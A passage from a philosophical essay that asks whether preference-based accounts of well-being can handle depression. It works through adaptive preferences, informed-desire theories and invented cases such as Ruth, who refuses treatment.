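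Bykvist keeps the first principle and rejects the second. To show why, he gives another case, in which a person is indifferent between two lives whichever one she leads. She would detest both (−20 each) if she led the first, and love both (20 each) if she led the second. If we look only at her preferences, the two lives are equally good for her. That seems absurd, since she would hate living one and love living the other. With three lives, the second principle can also produce a circular ranking, in which the first life is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first.

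His solution is to compare how a person would feel about each life if she were living it. In the grid, these are the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The man is better off in the city, because 6 is higher than 0. Nora is better off recovered, because 7 is higher than −3. The −5 she gives to recovery while she is depressed doesn't count, because she would no longer feel that way once she had recovered.

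I think this is the right answer for Nora, but it rests on assumptions that depression often violates. Bykvist assumes that a person has an attitude towards every life in the grid, which rules out someone who wants nothing. He also assumes that each attitude stays the same throughout a life, and says that he hasn't dealt with preferences that change over time. But in a real recovery, Nora is first ill and then well within one life. Finally, he assumes that we have already excluded irrational or inauthentic preferences, and many people would exclude some of Nora's. Idealising preferences in this way doesn't always remove the problem, since two well-informed versions of the same person could still have different ideals.

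We also need a way to compare a person's feelings in one life with her feelings in another. For Nora this is easy, because she dislikes one life and favours the other. If she would also dislike her recovered life, at −2, we would have to know whether −2 when she is recovered is really a milder dislike than −3 when she is depressed. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly a person favours a life by how much she prefers it to something she is indifferent to.

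Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, acknowledges a drawback of his solution, which is that a life can be better for you even if you wouldn't rank it higher while living it. The man in the city would say that he preferred the village, and Bykvist would have to tell him that he was better off in the city. Bykvist argues that any regret the man feels doesn't change this, because it has already lowered his opinion of his life in the city, which he still favours at 6.

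Accepting this is a large concession for a preference utilitarian, because it ranks lives by how much people favour the life they have, not by which life they prefer. It also implies that if Clare favours her sombre life at 4 and would favour a cheerful one at 9, the cheerful life is better for her, however strongly her ideals tell her to reject it. Bykvist counts only the attitude that each possible version of a person has to her own life, but an ideal like Clare's is meant to apply to the other lives too. He could avoid the result only by arguing that the cheerful Clare's attitudes weren't authentically hers.

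### Taking one's mood as given

Nora's grid shows what she would want in each condition, but not how she came to be in one. A person's actions can affect his mood, which can in turn affect what he wants to do. Dalton and Ghosal (2018), in *Self-fulfilling Mistakes*, study people who don't take this into account. Such a person picks the best action for his current state of mind, as if nothing he did would change it. They use "mistake" to mean that he could have done better by his own standards, without implying blame.

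*Characterizing Behavioral Decisions with Choice Data* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2013), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a man who gains 1 from having a drink and loses 2 from being drunk. Whether he thinks of himself as drunk or sober, a drink would add 1, so he has it. But drinking makes him drunk, and he ends up with 1 − 2 = −1. If he had seen that he was choosing between being drunk with a drink and sober without one, he would have gone without and ended up with 0.

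In that example, the man can end up in only one equilibrium. An unhappy equilibrium is more puzzling when a better one is also possible. Suppose Sam, who is also invented, can either withdraw from people or engage with them. Withdrawing puts him in a low mood, and engaging puts him in a high one. The table shows the value of each action to him in each mood.

| | In a low mood | In a high mood |
|---|---:|---:|
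| Withdraw | 1 | 2 |
| Engage | 0 | 4 |

In a low mood, Sam prefers withdrawing (1) to engaging (0). Withdrawing keeps his mood low, so he makes the same choice the next day. In a high mood, he prefers engaging (4) to withdrawing (2), and engaging keeps his mood high. Both patterns are stable, while other combinations, such as engaging in a low mood, don't last. If Sam realised that his mood depends on what he does, he would compare withdrawing in a low mood (1) with engaging in a high mood (4) and choose to engage.

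Two of the earlier explanations apply to Sam's refusal. What he wants depends on his mood, and he doesn't foresee that his mood would change. If a friend persuaded him to come out once, he would get 0 that day instead of 1, but he would wake up in a high mood and want to go out again, so the friend wouldn't have to persuade him a second time.

Depression rarely works like that. If Sam had to engage for 60 days before his mood improved, he would lose 60 points first, and his difficulty would be mainly that early loss. If he was so ill that engaging didn't improve his mood at all, he would be right to withdraw. The example applies best to someone whose mood responds to what he does, but who can't see this because he always withdraws when he is low.

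Dalton and Ghosal (2008), in *Behavioural Decisions and Welfare*, favour psychotherapy and other help that makes people more aware of how their actions affect them. They also conclude that more information or more options can leave someone who lacks this awareness worse off. Suppose Sam can also drink alone at home. In a low mood this is worth 1.5 to him, so he does it instead of just withdrawing. But drinking puts him in a very low mood, in which drinking is worth −2, withdrawing −3 and engaging −4, so he goes on drinking. Before he had the option to drink he was getting 1 a day, and now he gets −2.

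An observer could work out from Sam's choices that something is wrong if she saw what he does when drinking is also an option. If he could only withdraw or engage, she would see him do each for long periods at different times, and might conclude that he was indifferent between them. But if he were indifferent, then whenever one was among his best choices, the other would be too. Once he can also drink, he may still settle into engaging, but he never settles into withdrawing. Dalton and Ghosal prove a general result of this kind, using Amartya Sen's conditions for consistent choice. People who take their state of mind as given satisfy two of these conditions, but can break another that fully rational people satisfy.

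A broken condition shows that Sam isn't choosing from one fixed ranking, but not that he would be better off engaging. For that we need to know that engaging in a high mood, at 4, is better for him than withdrawing in a low mood, at 1. We can't learn this from his choices, because he never chooses between the two. Suppose we divide both numbers in the high-mood column by ten, so that withdrawing is worth 0.2 and engaging 0.4. He would still withdraw when low and engage when high, but he would be better off withdrawn in a low mood, since 0.4 is less than 1.

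Dalton and Ghosal follow Harsanyi in assuming that a person can compare the satisfaction he gets from one action in one state of mind with the satisfaction he gets from another action in another. They say that no meaningful judgement about his welfare is possible without this assumption. But it is hard to say when Sam makes the comparison. If he makes it while he is low, he may prefer the life he has, as Nora does while she is depressed. Like Bykvist, Dalton and Ghosal compare each life as it is for the person living it. Sam's case is harder than Nora's, though, because both of his numbers are positive, so we can't simply point out that he likes one life and dislikes the other.

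A hedonist would say that the numbers measure how good Sam feels, and that feeling better is better whatever mood he is in when we ask him. That makes the comparison possible in principle, but his preferences no longer determine which life is better for him.

### Depression as one of two stable states

Some psychologists have used similar ideas to explain depression, without mentioning choice. In *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) propose that symptoms cause one another, whereas doctors usually think of them as effects of an underlying illness. For example, a person who sleeps badly is tired and can't concentrate at work, so she worries and sleeps badly again.

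They suggest that these connections are stronger in some people than in others. For example, one person feels tired after a single bad night, while another hardly notices. In their model, when stress activates a few symptoms in a person with weak connections, the symptoms die down and she stays well or soon recovers. In a person with strong connections, the same stress is more likely to set off one symptom after another until she is depressed.

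Such a system can show hysteresis, which means that its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. *Modeling brain, symptom, and behavior in the winds of change*, a paper on symptom networks, explains that a depressed person tends to stay depressed until her stress falls far below the level that triggered the depression. Suppose that a woman becomes depressed when her stress reaches 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and recovers only when it falls below 3. At a stress of 5, she will be well if her stress has risen from 2, but still depressed if it has fallen from 8.

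The models differ in how much detail they include. *Modeling the Dynamics of Disease States in Depression* leaves out individual symptoms and describes a person's mood with a single number, negative when she has enough symptoms for a depressive episode and positive when she doesn't. Kossakowski, Gordijn and colleagues (2019), in *Applying a Dynamical Systems Model and Network Theory to Major Depressive Disorder*, developed a way to estimate from records of one person's symptoms whether she is likely to switch mood states.

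These models show how depression could outlast its cause, but they aren't evidence that anybody prefers to be depressed, because they describe symptoms and not wants. A person could be stuck in a stable state and want desperately to get out, as de Kenessey did when he lay in bed feeling handcuffed to the bedposts. He was unhappy, but he wasn't in an unhappy equilibrium in the sense used here, because he didn't prefer to stay.

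Preferring to stay unhappy is easily confused with being stuck in unhappiness because the same words can describe both. *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* raises the possibility that depression is a state in which a person's burden is as light as it can be when other people demand more of her than she feels able to give. That could mean that she has weighed up the burdens and prefers to withdraw, or equally that her mind and body have settled into a pattern that takes the least effort, whatever she would prefer.

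Preferences could still be part of the network. Pessimism and loss of interest are common in depression, and both make people more likely to turn down help. If Ruth refuses the choir because she is pessimistic, spends the evening alone and feels worse as a result, her refusal helps keep her depressed. Her preference for staying at home would be partly an effect of the illness and partly a reason it lasts so long.

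Hysteresis could also strengthen a false belief. Suppose Ruth became depressed when her stress reached 7, and her sister's help has since brought it down to 5. She feels no better, because she would recover only if it fell below 3. She might reasonably conclude that help makes no difference to her, and turn down the further help that would have brought her stress below 3. She would be right that the help so far hadn't made her feel better, but by refusing more she would not find out that it could.

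## Should wants that have adapted to bad conditions count?

If Ruth became certain that nothing could help her, she might eventually stop wanting to be well. A desire theorist would then have to count the loss of that frustrated desire as an improvement. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting her wants to poor options. They have mostly discussed these preferences in connection with poverty and the oppression of women.

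### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made the term standard. He set out the problem in *Sour grapes* (1982), an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, and again in a book, *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the titles, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we go by his preferences, he loses nothing by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so it would be odd to justify keeping them from him by saying he doesn't want them.

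Richard Holton, in a preface to Elster's book, points out that the fox is mistaken, because the grapes aren't sour. A preference utilitarian could treat this like any other false belief. A fox who was right about the taste and simply stopped wanting the grapes would be a harder case. Holton finds two objections to utilitarianism in Elster's account of such desires. The first is that if people came to want whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them, and a utilitarian couldn't choose between policies. The second is that it seems false that the fox does just as well without the grapes, even if he cheerfully makes the best of things.

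Elster judges a want by how the person came to have it. He doesn't object when people deliberately try to stop wanting what they can't have, as Stoics and Buddhists do, which he calls character planning. The fox's wants, by contrast, change without his noticing. Elster mentions some signs that help to tell the two apart. Someone who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving there has probably adapted, whereas a preference that comes from experience tends to last. People who adapt also tend to belittle what they can't have more than they need to, while people who plan their characters learn to value what they can have. And if a person still wants something out of reach, we can presume that her wants haven't simply adapted to her options.

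*Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin 1991) uses Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution to show that these signs can conflict. Suppose people would once have ranked industrial society above their old way of life. After living in it, they begin to imagine a fairer industrial society, and now they rank the one they have below their old way of life. They want something they can't get, which suggests that their wants are their own. But they have also reversed their ranking of the old society and the existing industrial one, which Elster tentatively took as a sign that their wants are not their own. Mongin also doubts that people before the Industrial Revolution could have ranked a society they had never known.

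In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never explains what is wrong with an adapted want. Colburn's answer is that such a want has an explanation that the person must be unaware of. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he did so because he couldn't reach them, whereas a Stoic can say openly why he gave up wanting to be rich. Colburn rejects two other answers. The problem can't just be that the want formed unconsciously, because people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to. Nor can it be that the person would disapprove of the want on reflection. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes and disapproves of herself for it, yet her reluctance seems more her own than her disapproval does.

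By these tests, Ruth's wish to be well has not adapted. She has kept it for eleven years while doubting that she can get well. If she told herself that healthy people were shallow and that she didn't want to be one of them, she would be more like the fox.

### Learning to want little

In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Amartya Sen wrote about people who have been poor or powerless for most of their lives, such as beggars without hope, landless labourers and housewives under their husbands' control. They can't spend every day grieving over what they lack, so they learn to want only what seems possible and to enjoy small mercies. Sen thought it a serious mistake to conclude from this that they lose little by being poor.

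He often cited a survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were generally worse off. The survey asked about health, not wants, but it suggests how much low expectations can change what people say about their own lives.

Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, separates Elster's complaint, that adapted preferences aren't autonomous, from the criticism made by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which starts from what people lack. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes several women in India. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and didn't complain. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh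 who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they asked the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

Cases like these support an argument against using preferences as the standard of a person's good.

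1. On a preference standard, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer.
2. Some deprived people have come to prefer what they have, or no longer want anything better.
3. So, on a preference standard, their deprivation doesn't make them badly off.
4. They are badly off.
5. So the preference standard is false.

The argument also matters for policy. Suppose a government can afford one water pipe. The women in a village with a dirty well want the pipe with a strength of 2, because they have never had one. People in a richer village, who already have a pipe, want a second with a strength of 6. A government that adds up preferences will give the richer village its second pipe. It could also save money by keeping the poorer village from learning how other people live.

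A preference utilitarian can question step 2. A woman who has never thought about piped water hasn't ranked her dirty well above it. Jayamma didn't waste time yearning for equal pay, but that doesn't mean she would have turned it down. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, and put up with it as part of a woman's lot. None of them clearly preferred her deprivation to something better. Relying on revealed preferences would be a mistake here, because the women's choices could show only how they ranked the options they had.

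This is a good reply, but it works better for Vasanti than for the women in the desert. Vasanti wanted to be safe, and her husband frustrated that desire. If the women in the desert didn't want clean water, the dirty well didn't frustrate a desire for it, and a desire theorist has the same difficulty as with depressed people who want almost nothing. He can point out that dirty water makes children ill, and that their mothers certainly wanted them to be healthy. He can also say that the women would have wanted clean water if they had known they could have it. But then he is counting a preference they would have had as well as the ones they did have.

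Nussbaum asks which preferences should guide a country's basic political principles, which is a narrower question than what well-being is. She rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally for this purpose. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that what people want hardly matters once a philosopher has worked out what is good for them. A desire theorist could agree with her about constitutions. He might think that clean water should be a right because so many other desires depend on it, including desires that people will form only after they get it.

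### Contented people and miserable people

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation broadly, as subjective well-being that is higher than a person's circumstances warrant. In depression, it is often lower. Someone with a comfortable home and a loving family can feel wretched every day. She says that her life is going badly, even if she refuses help.

Hedonists can explain what is wrong with her life much more easily than with the life of someone who has adapted successfully. Nussbaum takes an epigraph from a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife writes about the filthy rooms where her husband's family kept the women. A doctor had assumed that the women suffered constantly there, but the wife says he was wrong, because people who think little of themselves don't find neglect unjust and so aren't hurt by it. If she is right, a hedonist has to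 agree that the neglect itself did the women little harm, although he can object to any illness it caused.

The programme in Andhra Pradesh raises a further difficulty for the desire theorist. Nussbaum reports that the women became much more discontented. On a simple count of feelings or frustrated desires, this was a harm, and the programme might have left the women worse off if the authorities had done nothing afterwards. Nussbaum also reports that the women were pleased with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. The desire theorist can reply that their later preferences favour the new life, but he can't be sure that people will always be glad to have learned what they were missing.

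An objective list theorist can say that the contented wife and Ruth, the miserable patient, are both badly off, since the wife lacks freedom and respect and Ruth lacks enjoyment. This judgement is much harder to justify in the wife's case, because it overrules her own. Ruth has already said that her life is bad, so agreeing with her does not overrule her, though insisting that she take the tablets may.

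### In defence of adapted wants

Giving up a hope is often sensible. A man who wanted to be a professional footballer and finds at thirty that he isn't good enough would do well to care about something else. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009 partly on these grounds. He saw no reason to ignore what someone wants now if she has stopped wanting what she can't have and approves of the change on reflection. On his view, it is enough that the footballer can look back on the change and approve of it, even if he didn't plan it as a Stoic would.

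Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who works on disability, objected to using adaptation to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Many say that their lives go well and that they don't wish to be cured. Critics reply that these people have only adapted to a bad situation. But disabled people's reports are some of the best evidence that the situation isn't bad, so critics can't reject those reports by assuming that it is. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone who is happy with a life that other people look down on.

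Her objection doesn't apply to depression in general, because most depressed people say they feel terrible. But it is a reason to be careful with Clare, who approves of her solitary and sombre life. A visitor who is sure no sane person could want such a life might call her preference adapted without asking how she came to have it. He wouldn't have to reject her account of how she feels, though, because she would agree that she is miserable.

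In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader denied that women who accept bad treatment have lost the ability to judge for themselves. She argued that they are often making the best bargain they can. For some of the years Vasanti stayed in her marriage, she thought she might still have children. If leaving meant losing that chance and having nowhere to live, she could have ranked a marriage without violence first, a violent marriage second and destitution last. Her choice to stay would then be no evidence of poor judgement, since she had no better option. Khader still used the term "adaptive preferences", but for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably give up under better conditions.

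Many people seem to agree with Khader. The paper *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey in which laypeople considered the case of a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought her attitudes had adapted, but tended to see them as rational, free and true to who she was. The survey shows that many people can think of a want as adapted without thinking something is wrong with the person who has it, though it can't settle whether such attitudes are rational.

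Ruth's refusals may also be partly a bargain, if every treatment she has been offered is hard on her. A better treatment would then help, but it wouldn't correct any pessimism caused by her illness.

Dale Dorsey took the defence further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference in itself. Two women might want the same quiet life in a village and have it, though one grew up loving the place and the other came to love it after failing to find work in the city. It would be strange if the village were good for only one of them when they now love it equally. And if a life without clean water is bad, the lack of clean water makes it bad, both for a woman who never had a chance of anything better and for one who gave up clean water on a whim.

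Dorsey seems right about what makes a life good or bad, but the history of a preference can still be useful evidence. When a person tries two jobs and keeps one, others can learn something about the jobs from her choice. When she decides that a job is dull after the employer has turned her down, they learn very little, because she would probably have said so however interesting the job was. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people can therefore give adapted ones less weight. A desire theorist who thinks that satisfying preferences is what *makes* a life good can't so easily explain why adapted ones should count for less.

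### Changing the want to fit the world

If satisfaction is all that matters, it shouldn't matter how people come to be satisfied. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that we can make a preference and the world match either by changing the world to give people what they want (the world-to-preference direction) or by changing what they want until they want what they have (the preference-to-world direction). Preference utilitarians usually have the first in mind. If Ben is starving, they would give him food rather than try to make him want to die. But they state their theory without specifying which to do.

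Zinke argues that changing a preference is sometimes right. A teenager, Ann, longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help. Her parents could try to interest her in painting or sport. Years later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her husband wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so they can't both be satisfied unless one of them comes to want something different.

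Someone might object that Ann also wants nobody to tamper with her dreams. Zinke replies that we could change that wish first, and then the dreams. This follows from the theory, since we don't frustrate a wish that Ann no longer has. Zinke admits that a wish that included its own preservation would be an exception, because removing it would frustrate it. Even then, a large enough gain in other satisfactions could outweigh that frustration.

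She then imagines a machine that removes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and replaces them with very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. The theory implies that everyone has a duty to plug in and to plug in everyone else.

Suppose that Ruth wants to be well with a strength of 10, so she is at −10 while ill. A cure would bring her to +10, and removing the wish would bring her to 0. If the machine replaced it with a wish of strength 12 to be ill, she would be at +12, and the machine would have done more for her than the cure. It would also have to remove her aversion to how she feels. If experiences are unpleasant only because people have a certain desire about them, as Ventham argues, that might end her misery. If they are unpleasant for another reason, Ruth would go on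 suffering and be glad of it.

A preference utilitarian can't avoid the problem by forbidding all changes to what people want, because treating depression changes what they want too. Ruth might leave hospital with a new enthusiasm for the choir. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy the preferences people have, and change them only when we can't satisfy them. This gives the right advice for Ruth, who should get treatment and not the machine. It also lets someone with an incurable condition stop longing for a cure. But the rule is risky to apply to depression because it depends on what is possible, and someone who wrongly believes that she can't recover would conclude that she ought to stop wanting to.

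Zinke mainly doubts whether a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should determine their own desires, or that changing someone's desires too much threatens her identity. Neither reason obviously fits a theory that values only satisfied preferences.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit imagines offering you an addictive drug and a lifetime supply of it. The offer works in the preference-to-world direction because it gives you a new want and the means to satisfy it, rather than something you already want. Suppose that each day your desire for the morning's injection has a strength of 5 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 4. Each day then adds a net 1 to your total, so a theory that sums all your desires implies that the injections make your life better.

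Parfit avoided this result by counting only global preferences, since you would prefer your life as a whole without the addiction. He had another reason for counting only these. Suppose you could have either fifty wonderful years or an endless life in which each day was only just worth living. Summing your desires eventually makes the endless life better for you, whereas going by your global preference can make the fifty years better, as most people would say.

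The global version also gives a sensible answer about Ruth. She would prefer a life in which she was well, and that preference counts against her current life even though she turns down each offer of help. Her daily wish to be left alone is not counted separately.

It gives Clare a very different answer, because she prefers her sombre life as a whole and her daily aversion to feeling wretched no longer counts. If that aversion doubled from 12 to 24 while her approval stayed at 10, the daily sum would fall from −2 to −14, but the global ranking wouldn't change as long as she kept the same overall preference. The theory rules out the pointless injections, but it also excludes Clare's daily aversion, which is the best evidence that something is wrong.

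That seems like a mistake, because the two daily desires are so different. Nobody loses anything by never craving the drug. Clare wants to stop feeling wretched because of how she feels, and she would have good reason to want this whatever she thought about her life as a whole. A desire theorist could count people's aversions to their present feelings along with their global preferences. He could then say that Clare is badly off in one respect and getting what she wants in another, but he would need to weigh these against each other, which the global version was meant to avoid.

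A life can also rank first without being good. Nora, who disliked her depressed life but disliked the thought of recovery more, would rank staying depressed first. It would be absurd to conclude that her life was going well. The global theorist has to ask whether Nora favours the life at all, as well as whether she prefers it to others. Clare does favour hers, so this correction doesn't change the answer about her.

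### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson described a pill that poses a problem even for someone who considers his life as a whole. He imagined being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace all these attachments with a desire for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Taking it would let him satisfy more desires over his lifetime.

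Under a theory that sums desires, Arneson should swallow the pill. Rawls had complained that if satisfaction is all that matters, people must be ready to drop any loyalty to get more of it. The global version seems to help, since Arneson prefers his present life. But after taking the pill he might prefer the new one just as firmly, and a stronger pill could make sure that he approved of it. The theorist would have to choose between the two preferences, as in Nora's case, where her preference depended on the life she led.

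One way to avoid this problem is to deny that we can compare how well off he would be in the two lives. Then, as Arneson noted, we should be neither glad nor sorry for a friend who took the pill by accident. But most people would be sorry, and would want to stop him if they arrived in time.

Another option is to give weight to satisfying the preferences people already have, but none to creating new preferences and satisfying them. Satisfying Arneson's new enthusiasm for television would then have no weight, while leaving Sam would count as a loss. But once the pill has worked, Arneson no longer wants to be with Sam, so the theorist must hold that an unfulfilled past desire can be bad for someone. Tully's example of the man who once wanted to be an astronaut makes that hard to accept in general. Perhaps it matters that the pill takes Arneson's desires away, whereas the would-be astronaut outgrew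 his.

The rule that creating new desires never benefits anyone has an awkward consequence for treating depression, because it implies that recovery would not directly benefit a person who wanted nothing while she was ill, however much she loved her life afterwards. The problem is smaller for Ruth, since she already wants to be well. Clare could argue that a treatment that made her love company would be no different from Arneson's pill.

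She may be right, but many people had friends and work they loved before depression took these attachments away. For them, treatment is more like an antidote to the pill. A desire theorist who thinks that Arneson should keep his loyalties has the same reason to want these people to regain theirs. It would help to know whether Clare loved company before she became ill. Someone who has been depressed since childhood may have no earlier attachments to recover, and a rule that protects old desires can't explain why treatment would be good for her.

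## Does it help to count only informed or endorsed preferences?

Few preference utilitarians want to count every preference as they find it. If Ruth turned down a drug because she had confused it with another, she would change her mind once someone pointed out the mistake, and going without the drug in the meantime would do her no good. One common repair is to replace actual preferences with idealised ones, which people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. Another is to count only the preferences that people endorse. Either way, Ruth's good still depends on her attitudes, but her refusing something no longer settles whether it would be good for her.

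### What would she want if she knew more?

Harsanyi distinguished what he called people's true preferences from the preferences they show in their behaviour, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Ruth's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counts only true preferences in his sums. According to Heathwood, Sidgwick had considered a similar idea a century earlier. He asked what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to get it, but he didn't adopt this as his own account of a person's good.

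Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, counted a desire as rational if it would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter, without anyone arguing with her or telling her what is worth having. For example, a man who wants to be a professor only because his parents admired professors might lose the desire after picturing the actual working week often enough.

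Railton added an adviser, who is a fully informed version of the person. In a definition that Loeb (1995) quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. Railton's example is a dehydrated traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk, which would make him worse. His adviser would want him to want clear fluids instead.

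The philosopher James Griffin showed why it helps to ask what the informed self wants for the actual one. If Griffin knew all about caviar, he might want some, but he hasn't acquired the taste, so giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him. Ruth's choir may be a similar case. An informed Ruth who knew the pleasure of singing with others might want it for herself, but the actual Ruth would get nothing from it if she can't currently enjoy anything. As the actual Ruth's adviser, the informed Ruth would know this and might want her to start treatment first and try the choir later.

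All three accounts work well when a refusal rests on a false belief. If Ruth refuses a treatment only because she underestimates its chance of working, her informed self would know the real chance and accept the treatment. Her informed self would also know things that Ruth can't find out by staying at home, such as how an evening at the choir would go.

A desire theorist can often reach the same result without idealising preferences. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Eating it would satisfy one desire but frustrate many others, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike, so on balance it would be a mistake. The theorist doesn't have to guess whether an informed person would stop wanting the pie. Similarly, when Ruth refuses treatment, she satisfies her wish to be left alone but frustrates her wish to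 be well.

Information helps less when Ruth's mood is the obstacle. If depression has lowered the value she puts on recovery, she may refuse treatment even when she knows the correct odds. She can learn that she would value recovery highly once she had recovered, and still not care about it now. Brandt would have her picture the recovered life repeatedly, but this may not move her, just as the Grand Canyon didn't move de Kenessey when he was depressed, though he saw it clearly. Sidgwick's emotional forecast would require Ruth to feel now some of the pleasure she would feel later, and getting her to feel it comes close to curing her first.

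Information may not change a refusal that rests on values. Clare already knows what her sombre life is like, and more facts about company might only confirm that she doesn't want to become someone who loves it. Her adviser would share her ideal. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the instrumental conception of reason our clearest notion of what it is to have reasons to act. On that conception, a person reasons badly if she chooses poor means to her ends, whatever those ends are, and Clare's means fit her ends very well.

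People who admire the painter for refusing accountancy will think this is how it should be. But the same reasoning protects the desire of a woman who learned in childhood that she was worthless and now wants to be punished. If no amount of exposure to the facts would remove that desire, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Her informed self would give up any plainly false beliefs, such as that she ruined her sister's life. But informed-desire theorists usually supply only value-free facts, which can't correct her belief that she deserves to suffer.

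### Whose mood does the adviser have?

Suppose Ruth learned every relevant fact overnight but woke up as depressed as before. According to the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022), sadness draws people's attention to whatever is negative or threatening, brings bad memories to mind and leads them to read ambiguous events pessimistically. It also makes ordinary tasks feel overwhelmingly hard. Most people accept such impressions without checking them. An adviser in this condition might know all the odds and still tell Ruth not to bother.

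Harsanyi could reply that depression isn't the state of mind best suited to rational choice, and give the adviser a healthy mood. He would then have to explain why a healthy mood is better suited. One possible reason is that a depressed person may get things wrong that a healthy person would get right, but a well-known line of research casts doubt on this.

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press or not press a button and then judge how much control they had over a green light. In one version the light came on three quarters of the time whatever the students did. Students who weren't depressed thought they had a fair amount of control, while depressed students judged more accurately that they had little. Alloy and Abramson asked in their title whether depressed people were "sadder but wiser", and the idea that depressed people see some things more accurately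 became known as depressive realism. If this were true in general, choosing the most accurate adviser on what someone should want might mean choosing a depressed one.

Later evidence is much weaker. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found an overall difference of only 0.07 standard deviations. The depressed participants were also too positive on average, but less so than the others. In 2022, Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task with about 250 online workers and 134 students, after publishing their analysis plan. They found no link between symptoms of depression and either accuracy about control or overconfidence in a separate task.

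Depressed people seem to be about as accurate as anyone else on tasks like these, so the failure to replicate doesn't show that they are usually wrong. Their errors may be larger when they think about their own futures. Daniel Strunk and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict events in their own lives and then checked the results. People with many symptoms of depression were too pessimistic, and people with few were too optimistic. Ruth's view of the choir is more like these predictions than like a judgment about a green light, which suggests that better information would improve some of her predictions. Healthy people's predictions would also need correcting, in the other direction.

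Even if two advisers correctly predicted the chance of recovery, the side effects and how much Ruth would later enjoy singing, one might find the prospect appealing and the other pointless. We would then need something other than accuracy to decide which of them to listen to.

### Can one adviser know every life?

Full-information theories also require the adviser to know what each possible life would be like to live. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this for all of them at once. He discusses an Amish person whose experience of life depends partly on knowing little about the alternatives. An adviser who knew about every other life couldn't experience it that way. Similarly, an adviser who knows that Ruth's depression will lift in March can't feel the hopelessness of being certain that it never will.

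Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and then giving back all her memories. But a person who suddenly remembered hundreds of lives might not judge them sensibly, and she might reach a different verdict if the memories came back in another order.

Rosati (1995) groups the theories of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts and raises a related worry about who the adviser is. What people notice and care about depends on their character, so a shy person and a bold one notice and care about different things at the same party. To appreciate every life, the adviser would need traits that don't fit together in one person. If she did have them all, she would be so unlike Ruth that Ruth might reasonably ask why this stranger's wants should decide what is good for her.

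A defender of informed preferences can require the adviser to know only the lives relevant to the choice, rather than every possible life. For Ruth's decision about treatment, those are life with depression and life without it. Ruth has experienced both, and so have people who have recovered. Those who have recovered are the closest real-life equivalent to Railton's adviser. They may have forgotten how bad the early weeks of treatment were, and Ruth may no longer clearly remember how it felt to be well, but these are ordinary failures of memory. The reply is less helpful for someone who has been depressed since childhood and has never known life without depression.

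Even if Ruth's adviser is a perfectly informed version of herself, that adviser might not wish her well. Heathwood notes that the adviser could find her ignorant former self pathetic and feel only disdain. We could stipulate that the adviser wants what is good for Ruth, but then the theory becomes circular, because it defines Ruth's good as whatever someone who wanted Ruth's good would want for her.

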